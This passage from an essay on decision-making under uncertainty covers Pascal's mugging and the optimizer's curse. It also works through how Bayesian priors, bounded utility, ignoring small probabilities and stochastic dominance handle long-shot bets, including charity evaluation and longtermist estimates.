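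Karnofsky said that his model also works if the logarithm of an act's value is normal, which makes the value itself log-normal, with a heavier tail. The algebra carries over, but the conclusion about large claims changes, because an act's expected value differs from the value at the centre of the logarithmic scale. Suppose the logarithm of the true value has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and estimates are typically off by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, so the logarithm of the error also has a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of X is then corrected to √X × e<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 1.28√X.

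A power law has a still heavier tail. For example, the chance that an act's value exceeds x might be 1/x<sup>1.5</sup>. With the same errors, the corrected value of a large estimate X is then X/e, or about 37 per cent of X, however large X is.

| Estimate X | Normal prior, error X | Log-normal prior, error by a factor of 2.7 | Power-law prior, error by a factor of 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 41 | 368 |
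| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,284 | 368,000 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 1.28 million | 3.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

The error is roughly as large as the estimate in every column, but the corrected values for an estimate of a million range from a millionth to a third of a million.

The last two columns are too generous to the mugger, because being off by a factor of 2.7 leaves no room for a claim that is simply baseless. So suppose instead that the true value is either X or nothing. Let p(X) be the prior probability that it is X, and let the evidence have a likelihood ratio of R. As long as the claim remains improbable, its expected value is about

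R × p(X) × X.

If p(X) falls faster than X rises, larger claims need stronger evidence to be worth as much. If it falls more slowly, the mugger can win by raising his offer. Karnofsky called this the crucial question and thought that any prior that fell too slowly would have strange and problematic implications. A complexity prior falls too slowly, for the same reasons that its expected values diverge.

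Even if a prior's probabilities fall faster than the stakes rise, modest evidence may be enough to make up the difference. Suppose every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and the chance of saving more than x lives is (10/x)<sup>1.5</sup>. Then one charity in 1,000 saves more than 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves more than 100,000. The second kind is a thousand times rarer but a hundred times more valuable, so the evidence for it has to be only ten times stronger to compensate, which is a little over three bits.

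People are routinely convinced of things that had much less than a one-in-a-million chance beforehand. If you run into an acquaintance in a foreign city, the prior odds against its being that person may have been billions to one, but one good look is enough to convince you. The critics suggested a test for anyone who thinks his prior for a claim is as low as the normal model requires. He imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if the claim is true and is otherwise fair. If forty heads in a row would change his mind, his prior can't be much below one in a trillion.

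Karnofsky replied that all models are simplifications, and that nobody had offered a better one with different implications. He also denied that his argument ruled out charities that try to prevent human extinction. He meant it to defeat only the argument that one should support them if there is any chance of success. His formula seems to give a much stronger conclusion, but only this weaker one survives the criticism. Ord made a similar point when he agreed that estimates need shrinking but said that the mugger's case did not call for a normal or log-normal prior.

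The tails of the errors matter as much as those of the prior. titotal notes that long-tailed errors make the optimizer's curse worse, while long-tailed true effects make it milder. A commenter on *How we plan to approach uncertainty in our cost-effectiveness models* argued that the curse does little harm to a ranking if the true effects have thicker tails than the errors, because an extreme estimate then usually comes from an extreme effect. This applies to large differences between vaccines and other programmes, since trials limit how wrong the estimates can be. At the other extreme, the mugger can say "a googolplex" as easily as "ten", so his number is almost no evidence of how many lives are at stake.

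That is a good reason to give the number no weight, which leaves the victim with his prior average. But a complexity prior has no average, and shrinkage can't fix that. Some other argument, such as Hanson's, has to show that enormous effects are rare enough for the average to exist.

### Whether anyone knows the prior

Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), presented the Bayesian correction as a straightforward solution. Christian Smith, who had worked as a research analyst at GiveWell, disagreed in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He grants that the method suits an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of how those projects turned out. Philanthropists seldom have either, and nobody has had a chance to collect them for novel causes.

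He borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman for a simple solution to a hard problem, where the solution requires something we don't have, in this case the prior. To show how little basis many numbers have, he tries to estimate the chance that somebody will simulate a whole human brain in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000.

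The choice of prior can matter a lot even for ordinary charities. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, took an estimate of 100 dollars per life saved for treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, and assumed that this put it in the top 5 per cent of a log-normal distribution of such programmes. He calculated that a programme in the middle of the distribution would cost 260 dollars per life saved if the middle 95 per cent of programmes differ by a factor of 10 in cost-effectiveness, and 4,500 dollars if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

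An analyst can sometimes infer the prior from the estimates. If errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus that of the errors. So if the estimates have a standard deviation of 112 lives and the errors have one of 50, the true values must have one of about 100. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that Smith and Winkler's paper and one of his own, published a year later, both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a family of methods that can be used to learn about a whole group in this way. But this requires knowing how large the errors are, and titotal observes that good data on errors exist mainly where there was little uncertainty to begin with. Similar programmes also tend to share the same errors, which weakens the optimizer's curse, so a correction that assumes errors are independent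 of one another is too large.

No such data could settle the dispute about tails, because experience can show that enormous effects are uncommon but not that they are uncommon enough to ignore. Suppose careful studies of 1,000 charities found none that did a million times as much good as the average. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of such charities would still be about 3 in 1,000, and at that rate they would add 3,000 times the average to the expected value of a charity picked at random.

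Karnofsky doesn't claim to have written down the right prior. He thinks his intuition draws on far more experience than he could list, and that a formula that leaves most of it out may be less accurate. Christian Smith finds it odd to call this a Bayesian adjustment. He argues that a person who can't describe his prior may not have one, and that describing it would be enough to do the calculation. Smith would call Karnofsky's approach ordinary critical thinking. He advises looking at a problem through several models and funding projects whose results one can observe.

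The complaint about the name is fair, but anyone who wants an expected value still faces the problem. In Smith and Winkler's formula, a prior with unlimited spread leaves the estimate unchanged. A donor who leaves out the prior because he can't justify one is therefore acting as if effects of every size were equally likely, which is harder to defend than almost any guess at a prior. Christian Smith avoids this only because he is willing to decide without a single expected value for each option.

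### What charity evaluators do

GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) responds to critics who said that the optimizer's curse was biasing GiveWell's choices towards uncertain programmes. GiveWell's models multiply the size of a problem by a programme's effect on it, then divide by the cost. Its staff now discount the doubtful inputs before doing this calculation, because they find it easier to judge the plausibility of an effect on income than that of a final cost-effectiveness figure.

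The largest discount applies to deworming. A follow-up to a trial in Kenya found that children who received deworming treatment earned about 10 per cent more as adults. Nobody has replicated this result, and the effects on schooling seem too small to explain it. In an updated estimate, GiveWell starts from a prior of about 1 per cent and raises it to only about 1.4 per cent after accounting for the trial, or 13 per cent of the measured effect. By Smith and Winkler's formula, this amounts to treating the trial's error as four to five times the spread of the prior.

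The 13 per cent figure depends on the trial's result. If the trial had found 20 per cent with the same error, the formula would give a best guess of about 1.8 per cent, or 9 per cent of the measured effect.

Estimates based on better evidence get a smaller discount. GiveWell keeps 74 per cent of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, but it applies little or no discount to the measured effect of preventive malaria medicine because the trials were sound and consistent.

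GiveWell also found places where it had trusted noisy data too much. To account for insecticide resistance, it had reduced its estimate of mosquito nets' effectiveness by 59 per cent in Chad but only 14 per cent in neighbouring Nigeria, because it had averaged each country's tests separately. In many countries the test results ranged from no mosquitoes dying to all of them dying. GiveWell's figures also implied that rotavirus vaccine could address 2 per cent of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar and 36 per cent in the Nigerian state of Bauchi, although the vaccine had cut severe gastroenteritis by 54 per cent in an Indian trial. GiveWell planned to fix the resistance figures by moving them towards a regional average or by using another group's Bayesian model.

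Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism, recommended simulating the range of possible results for each programme and ranking programmes by a low percentile, such as the 20th. GiveWell declined because its inputs already include its doubts, and a second discount would count them twice. Karnofsky's critics had raised the same point about his formula, which suits a raw measurement but not an estimate that already allows for the rarity of large effects. Haber's rule would also give a score of zero to any programme with less than an 80 per cent chance of achieving anything, however much it might achieve.

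titotal only partly accepts GiveWell's defence. If two programmes receive the same scrutiny and one is still far more uncertain, GiveWell appears to treat the two final estimates as equally trustworthy, and the selection among them would still favour the noisier one. This would be a fault if the final estimates were still raw measurements. If each one really is the average true value given all the evidence, no further correction is needed. GiveWell concedes that it can't tell which is the case, since it never observes the true effect of deworming on income.

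Evaluators also disagree about how sceptical to be. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, thinks GiveWell generally interprets evidence more sceptically than it does, though GiveWell counts more secondary benefits. In 2022 Coefficient Giving estimated that its methods made the same grants look 18 per cent more cost-effective than GiveWell's did, and it used that factor when comparing the two organisations' grants.

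GiveWell still warns on its cost-effectiveness page that its estimates "should not be taken literally". It uses them mainly to decide whether a programme clears a minimum standard, not to rank the programmes that do. Reviews of past grants are now providing some evidence of the estimates' accuracy. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell staff discuss a review that found about twice as much impact per dollar as they had expected, and one of them, Alex Cohen, concludes that the original estimates are "pretty noisy". A single better-than-expected result is no evidence against the optimizer's curse, which concerns the average over many choices. But enough of these reviews would show how far GiveWell's estimates tend to be from the measured results, which is part of what Christian Smith said was lacking, at least for the kinds of programme GiveWell funds.

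## Keeping the probability and changing the decision rule

A better prior can't help when the chances are already known. Suppose you can bet everything you own, double or nothing, on a coin that lands in your favour 51 per cent of the time, and can bet it all again whenever you win. Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so someone who maximises expected value always plays another round.

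| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | Winnings in that case | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 per cent | 2 times the stake | 1.02 times the stake |
| 20 | 1.4 in a million | 1,048,576 times the stake | 1.49 times the stake |
| 100 | 5.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> times the stake | 7.2 times the stake |

The game's prize and odds are known, so there is no error for a leverage penalty or shrinkage to correct. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything, even though playing another round always has a higher expected value than stopping.

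Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022) includes a version of this bet with the whole Earth as the stake. The economist Tyler Cowen was interviewing Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, and said he felt very strongly that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then offered him a 51 per cent chance of a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing.

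Bankman-Fried first wanted to confirm that the two Earths could not interact. If they could, people might have colonised the second one anyway, and it wouldn't double the value. He also asked how anyone would know the offer was real. He then set both doubts aside and considered the pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, he answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". He gave no reason to stop playing, though he never quite said he would play.

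At Bankman-Fried's sentencing for fraud, Judge Kaplan called him a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. Cowen (2024) then reprinted the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. The judge also said that the money Bankman-Fried risked was not his to use. Risking it would be wrong at any odds, so the fraud doesn't refute the reasoning about Earths.

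### Fifty thousand small risks

A similar problem arises without the rule of maximising expected value. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent.

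| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 0.905 |
| 13,809 | 10<sup>13,809</sup> | just below one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | below 10<sup>−21</sup> |

Every exchange looks like a bargain, but anyone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory prefers an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough payoff to any sure good. A timid theory sometimes refuses a slight cut in probability however much the payoff rises, and does so however strictly we define "slight". A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. The proof goes as follows:

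1. Suppose a theory is not timid. Then there is some size of cut, say 0.1 per cent, for which a large enough increase in the payoff always compensates.
2. Start with any sure payoff. Cut its probability by 0.1 per cent and raise the payoff enough to make the new prospect better than the old one.
3. Repeat this n times. The probability is now 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which eventually falls below any positive number. It falls below one in a million when n reaches 13,809. If the theory allows cuts of only a millionth of one per cent, this takes about 1.4 billion steps.
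4. If the ranking is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. The theory therefore prefers a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to the original sure thing, which makes it reckless.

Nothing in the proof multiplies a probability by a value, and every payoff is finite.

Giving up transitivity lets you accept every exchange without thinking the last ticket better than the first. Francis, in *Summary*, asks how the last deal could fail to be better than the first if each deal is better than the one before. There is also a practical problem, because someone who prefers the original ticket to the last one would pay the devil to go back to it and then start exchanging again. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it fair to take the idea more seriously given the drawbacks of the alternatives.

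The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a more relaxed answer. He treats formal decision theory as an optional tool, so a person who uses it to choose insurance needn't follow it to his death. This is sensible advice, but the dying person has to accept or refuse each ticket with or without a theory. If he stops at any point, he refuses ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1 per cent cut in his chances. Schwitzgebel's answer only spares him from having to justify where he stopped.

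He could say that 0.1 per cent of an enormous payoff is a lot to lose. Beckstead and Thomas answer this with a raffle that has a 10 per cent chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Someone offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves 999. Each further modification multiplies the number saved by ten if the machine works, and reduces it by one if it malfunctions. After 1,000 modifications, there is a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives, and a malfunction saves nobody. Anyone who thinks the original raffle is at least as good as the final one has to reject one of these modifications, even though it multiplies the number saved by ten 99 times in a hundred and saves one fewer the other time.

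### The case for recklessness

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. His main example is a donor with 2,000 dollars. She can save one person from malaria for certain, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be everywhere in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Wilkinson shares the intuition that choosing the research is wrong, but he doesn't trust that intuition.

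People's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that one in a million is effectively zero, but a weaker reason to distrust someone who understands that the chance of an enormous payoff is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> and still wants to save the person with malaria instead.

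Wilkinson's other arguments don't depend on intuitions about the donor. Suppose someone isn't reckless, and would never give up saving ten lives for a one in a million chance of saving more, however many more. If he would give up saving one life for a one in a million chance of saving some enormous number N, his preferences depend on scale. If we multiply both numbers of lives by ten, he refuses the gamble, because he would be giving up saving ten lives for certain for a one in a million chance of saving 10 × N.

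Suppose instead that he wouldn't give up even a thousandth of a life for the gamble. Then there must be a sharp boundary somewhere between one in a million and certainty. Two probabilities on opposite sides of it can be as close together as you like, yet no benefit at the lower one is better than even the smallest benefit at the higher one. Without this boundary, he could get from certainty to one in a million by a series of improvements, as the dying person did. So anyone who rejects recklessness must let his preferences depend either on scale, as bounded utility does, or on minute differences in probability, as ignoring small probabilities does.

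Recklessness has its own drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas use it to construct a gamble that is better than each of its possible prizes. A reckless person would exchange any payoff for a 1/2 chance of some larger payoff x<sub>1</sub>, then x<sub>1</sub> for a 1/4 chance of some x<sub>2</sub>, then x<sub>2</sub> for a 1/8 chance of some x<sub>3</sub>, and so on. The gamble combines these chances, giving him x<sub>1</sub> with probability 1/2, x<sub>2</sub> with probability 1/4, x<sub>3</sub> with probability 1/8, and so on. It is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x<sub>2</sub> alone, which is better than x<sub>1</sub>, and the same reasoning applies to every other prize. This is the St Petersburg problem again, derived from recklessness without using expected values.

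A reckless person also has to pursue infinite payoffs. He prefers a tiny chance of a long enough life to any given number of years. An endless life is better still, so he prefers any chance of living forever, however small, to any finite life. The arithmetic of *Evaluating the Infinite* leads to the same conclusion. Even Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he knew of nobody who had thought about infinite utility and was happy with the result.

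Such a person might behave quite normally. Avoiding cigarettes is good for him anyway, and gives him longer to find a way to live for ever. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that avoiding lung cancer would then be only a minor reason not to smoke. They also describe a civilisation at the limits of technology that is almost sure infinite value is impossible. If it were reckless, it would probably spend nearly everything on seeking infinite value instead of building a utopia. After each failure, the chance of success would be slightly smaller but still worth pursuing.

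### Bounded utility

A ceiling on utility removes these problems and makes every expected utility finite. For a worked example, let the utility of x billion happy lives be

u(x) = 1 − 2<sup>−x</sup>.

Each additional billion lives closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling of 1.

| Happy lives | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000007 |
| 1 million | 0.0007 |
| 1 billion | 0.5 |
| 2 billion | 0.75 |
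| 10 billion | 0.99902 |
| A googolplex | just under 1 |

A probability p of saving a googolplex of lives has an expected utility of at most p. Saving one life for certain is therefore better whenever p is below about one in 1.4 billion, however large the mugger's number is. Bostrom's Pascal, who assigns a probability of 10<sup>−16</sup>, can refuse the mugger without changing that probability.

The curve also limits how long someone will keep betting double or nothing. Since u(2x) = u(x) × (1 + 2<sup>−x</sup>), a bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning is worth taking only if 0.51 × (1 + 2<sup>−x</sup>) is more than 1, which holds for stakes below about 58 million lives. Someone who starts with a million lives will double them six times if he keeps winning, then stop at 64 million. He would never bet the Earth, but his plan still loses the million lives about 98 per cent of the time. The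 lower part of the curve is almost straight, so the ceiling discourages these bets only when the stake is a noticeable fraction of the ceiling.

Someone who follows this curve is extremely cautious near the ceiling. They would rather save ten billion lives for certain than take a 99.9 per cent chance of saving any number, however large, because ten billion lives have a utility of 0.99902 and the gamble's expected utility is at most 0.999. In the raffle, they accept the first eight modifications but reject the ninth, because going from 100 billion lives to a trillion adds too little utility to outweigh a one in 1,000 chance of saving one life fewer.

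A defender can say that value itself levels off, or that value is unlimited but we should be averse to risk. Wilkinson finds levelling off plausible for money or apples, which are useful only for what they bring, but not for lives. One more happy life is as good for the person living it whether or not billions of others exist. (Mennen's view that copies of a life add little offers one way to deny this.)

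Risk aversion doesn't always help either. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a person's attitude to risk changes the weights of the probabilities rather than the shape of the utility curve. Suppose a cautious person squares the probability of any gain, so that one in a million counts as one in a trillion. If his utility is unlimited, the mugger only has to multiply his offer by another million. Beckstead and Thomas note that such a theory remains reckless unless utility has a ceiling.

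#### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Beckstead and Thomas's most serious objection is that timid theories make our choices depend on things we can't affect. Suppose there is a 99.9 per cent chance that a distant galaxy will contain ten billion happy lives and a 0.1 per cent chance that it will contain none. You can choose an option that creates 10<sup>80</sup> happy lives here if the galaxy is inhabited, or one that creates ten billion happy lives here if it is empty.

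| | Galaxy inhabited (99.9 per cent) | Galaxy empty (0.1 per cent) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create 10<sup>80</sup> lives if it is inhabited | 10<sup>80</sup> + 10 billion lives in total | 0 | 0.999 |
| Create 10 billion lives if it is empty | 10 billion lives in total | 10 billion lives in total | 0.99902 |

The curve ranks a 0.1 per cent chance of creating ten billion lives above a 99.9 per cent chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup>. If the galaxy were certain to be empty and the same chances depended on a die, the ranking would reverse. A defender can reply that the first option insures against a universe with nobody in it. That is a real reason to value it, but it's hard to believe the insurance is worth almost 10<sup>80</sup> lives.

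The same feature makes bounded utility favour some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was happy too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Suppose the past contained 30 billion happy lives, with a one in a million chance that its total value was actually zero. On the curve, adding a million lives only if the conspiracy theory is true then has a higher expected utility than adding a billion only if it is false. This is because, if the official history is right, the world is already so close to the ceiling that a billion more lives add almost no utility.

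Known happy lives in the past don't change how this particular curve ranks acts. If 30 billion people were certainly happy in ancient Egypt, every remaining distance from the ceiling is multiplied by the same factor, 2<sup>−30</sup>. Russell's (2021) *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* uses a rescaled version of this curve to show that a ceiling is compatible with ignoring known facts about distant places. It also shows what happens when lives can be bad. If we extend the curve to miserable lives, treating each as one happy life subtracted, then x billion of them have a utility of 1 − 2<sup>x</sup>, which falls without limit. The mugger could then go back to threats, because a threat to create 54 billion miserable lives, with a probability of 10<sup>−16</sup>, would outweigh every possible good.

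We could put a floor on utility by giving x billion miserable lives a utility of −(1 − 2<sup>−x</sup>). But then a 99.9 per cent chance of a googolplex of miserable lives counts as better than ten billion such lives for certain. Beckstead and Thomas find gambling with suffering like this even less acceptable than excessive caution about happiness.

The floor also makes the right choice today depend on how well people lived in the distant past. Anyone using this curve would have to study ancient Egypt, for example, before deciding what to do. Suppose the choice is between one billion happy lives for certain and an even chance of two billion or none. If nobody else exists, the curve with a floor ranks the certain billion higher. If ten billion people were miserable in the distant past, it ranks the gamble higher.

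### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that we treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this view. It is attractive because it doesn't change ordinary decisions. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million can value lives without limit, choose between medical treatments in the usual way, and dismiss both the mugger and the positronium research.

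Smith argues that we can't require people to calculate with perfect precision. Every decision theory lets us ignore events with a probability of zero, so he thinks a rule for real people must tolerate a small error and let them ignore events whose probability is almost zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore anything below one in a million, we may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three in a million, and eventually everything. Smith's preferred version, which he designed for the St Petersburg gamble, sets the threshold below the least probable outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes, so it ignores none of them. It therefore doesn't rule out recklessness in a simple choice like the donor's.

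Monton argues that life is too short for maximising expected value to be a good policy for bets with a one in a billion chance of success. The policy is good for someone who faces a bet often enough, because their average winnings will almost certainly be close to the expected value, but nobody lives long enough for such unlikely bets to average out. Wilkinson accepts that the shortness of life matters when people make decisions about their own lives. He thinks it matters less in morality, where very many people make separate decisions and the long shots that pay off can make up for those that fail.

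That reply works only if the bets are independent. If a billion donors each fund a different treatment with a one in a billion chance of success, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one treatment succeeds. But if a billion people each pay a mugger, their bets depend mostly on the same question, whether anybody has magic powers, and they all lose if nobody does.

#### Choosing a threshold

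Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold could exclude every bad long shot without also excluding some good ones. If we ignore probabilities up to 0.00001, we must still give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff. Someone whose threshold is one in a million would accept 13,808 of the devil's exchanges before refusing, and by then they would be almost certain to die. They would also prefer a chance just above the threshold of creating one life to a chance just below it of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives.

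Double or nothing also raises the question of whether to apply the threshold to a whole plan or to each step. A plan to play 21 rounds has about a 0.7 in a million chance of success, so he ignores its prize and plans to stop after 20. But if he wins 20 rounds, he has a 51 per cent chance of winning the next, which he can't ignore, so he will want to continue. If he applies the threshold to each round only when he comes to it, he will never choose to stop.

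#### Dividing up the outcomes

The simplest version of the rule also depends on how finely we describe what might happen. Suppose the devil offers an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in a vast number of slightly different ways, each with a probability far below one in a million. If we ignore all of them, the offer is worthless. A prize that depends on twenty coin tosses would be worthless too, because each sequence has a probability of just under one in a million.

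Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends. With a threshold of one in a million, we ignore the worst one-millionth and the best one-millionth of the total probability, and calculate the expected value from the rest. All the ways of living ten happy years are about equally good, so they are ranked together and keep nearly all of their probability. The mugger's reward is better than every other outcome and has a probability of only 10<sup>−16</sup>, so we ignore it.

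They call this tail discounting. The extreme outcomes still break ties, so a one-in-a-billion chance to save a life is worth taking if it's free, but not if it costs a penny, however many lives are at stake. Tail discounting is the most defensible version of the view, but it still has a sharp threshold. The objection about distant galaxies also applies to it, because Beckstead and Thomas's argument covers every timid theory.

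### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

As Russell describes him, Christian Tarsney accepts a much weaker decision rule, stochastic dominance alone. One act stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. This principle doesn't rank saving one life for certain against a small chance of saving many, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one life and the gamble is more likely to save at least two. On Tarsney's view, neither option is better, so you may choose either.

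The situation changes if you include the value of everything you can't affect and are uncertain about it. Saving one life brings the universe up to a given level only if the rest of the universe falls short of that level by one life or less. A gamble with a probability p of saving N lives does so if it succeeds and the rest falls short by N or less. So the gamble dominates if, for every level,

p × P(the rest falls short by at most N) ≥ P(the rest falls short by at most 1),

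with the left side larger for at least one level.

Suppose a total becomes about 2.7 times less likely with each billion lives it lies above or below your central estimate. Two chances in a billion of saving 700 million lives then stochastically dominate saving one life for certain, so anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must prefer the gamble, whether or not they calculate expected values. But at this level of uncertainty, a chance below about one in a billion can never dominate the certain life, however many lives it might save. Bostrom's Pascal may therefore keep a wallet worth one life. Stochastic dominance likewise requires you to play a round of double or nothing with a 51 per cent chance of winning if the stake is below about 40 million lives, but lets you refuse if it is larger.

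These results are attractive because they require many ordinary gambles and make extreme ones optional. Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of recklessness half-hearted, since it does not make paying the mugger worse than refusing. The limit also depends on how uncertain you are about distant places. If your uncertainty were ten million times wider, a probability of 10<sup>−16</sup> could be enough for the mugger to win without offering any new evidence about himself.

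#### What research would show

Wilkinson turns this dependence into an argument for recklessness. Historians know even less about the ancient Indus Valley than about ancient Egypt. Suppose a donor is so uncertain about how well life went there that funding a risky project stochastically dominates saving one life, so she must prefer the project. She could spend years on research and find out exactly how much value the Indus Valley contained. Any answer would add the same amount to the total value under either act, so if she isn't reckless and known background facts don't matter, she would conclude that the risky project is no better. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to prefer the project now while knowing that every possible discovery would make her give up that preference.

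Russell shows that reckless people have the same problem. If there are two independent gambles of the St Petersburg kind and the second has slightly better prizes, the second is clearly better. But it will pay a finite prize, and a reckless person prefers an unplayed ticket for the first gamble to any finite prize. He too knows that learning the second gamble's result would reverse his preference, whatever the result was. So the principle that Wilkinson relies on counts against recklessness as well.

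Russell finds a similar difficulty in the argument about distant galaxies. That argument relies on separability, the principle that which of two acts is better never depends on background facts that neither act affects. Lottery W is the St Petersburg gamble, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Lotteries X and Y each pay 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities, so each is worse than W by one life at every stage.

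We can link the lotteries by tossing one extra coin. If it lands heads, X pays 1 and Y pays twice W's payout minus 1. If it lands tails, X and Y swap payouts.

| Extra coin | W pays | X pays | Y pays | X and Y together | Two copies of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Separability implies that having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there. But the two options always contain the same total number of happy lives. So if only that number matters, separability is false, and what happens in a distant galaxy can affect which act is better.

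The galaxy argument still works if a defender of recklessness limits separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes, where this contradiction can't arise. Russell isn't sure what would justify the limited principle without also justifying the general one. He notes that we can keep separability in full by giving each region of the universe its own upper limit on value and adding up the regions' values. Then no number of happy lives in one galaxy could make up for a large enough loss in another, which is strange in a different way. He leaves the question open. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, maintains that the premises of the Egyptology argument survive the objections from Russell and from Zach Goodsell.

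### Uncertainty about the decision rule

Someone who finds a ceiling on utility more plausible than recklessness may still be unsure of it. Some philosophers treat uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility across the theories they consider possible. Beckstead and Thomas show that this approach makes a person reckless if they give any weight to a reckless theory.

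They assume that each theory ranks simple prospects by its own utility function, that the person also ranks them by a utility function of his own, and that he prefers one act to another if at least one theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with a positive weight on each. If any function in the sum has no upper bound, and none of the others cancels it, the sum has no upper bound either.

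For example, he might give a weight of 0.9999 to the curve above and 0.0001 to a function that counts lives in billions. The curve can contribute at most 0.9999. An offer of 10<sup>30</sup> lives at a probability of 10<sup>−16</sup> contributes 10 through the other function, so he accepts it even if that means giving up the best outcome the curve allows. If he gave the second function a smaller weight, the mugger could still win him over by offering more lives.

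Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman avoid this with a view they call My Favourite Theory, on which a person follows the theory he finds most plausible. If that theory has a ceiling, he can refuse the mugger. But if he is deciding between two theories, one with a ceiling and one without, he would pay if his confidence in the first fell from 51 to 49 per cent.

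## Testing the rules on claims about the far future

Longtermists believe that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. Far more people could live in that future than have lived so far, but none of them will if humanity dies out first. Even a slight reduction in the chance of extinction might therefore do enormous good. This argument doesn't rely on anyone having magical powers, so it is a fairer test of the rules than the mugger's story.

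### Bostrom's multiplication

The best-known figures come from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. His cautious estimate, which ignores space settlement and minds that run on computers, is 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. A billion people at a time, each living for a century, would reach that number in a billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, is then worth

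10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives.

His larger estimate is 10<sup>52</sup> lives, for a civilisation with mature technology. He gives it only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and considers lowering the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10<sup>−20</sup>. The value is

10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives.

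Bostrom wrote that this was a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10<sup>20</sup>. A reader asked about the discrepancy in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and someone who checked the calculation agreed that Bostrom's answer was ten billion times too low. The error doesn't damage his argument, since either number is far larger than the good anyone could do by ordinary means. But it is a little worrying that an answer can be wrong by a factor of ten billion and still look as reasonable.

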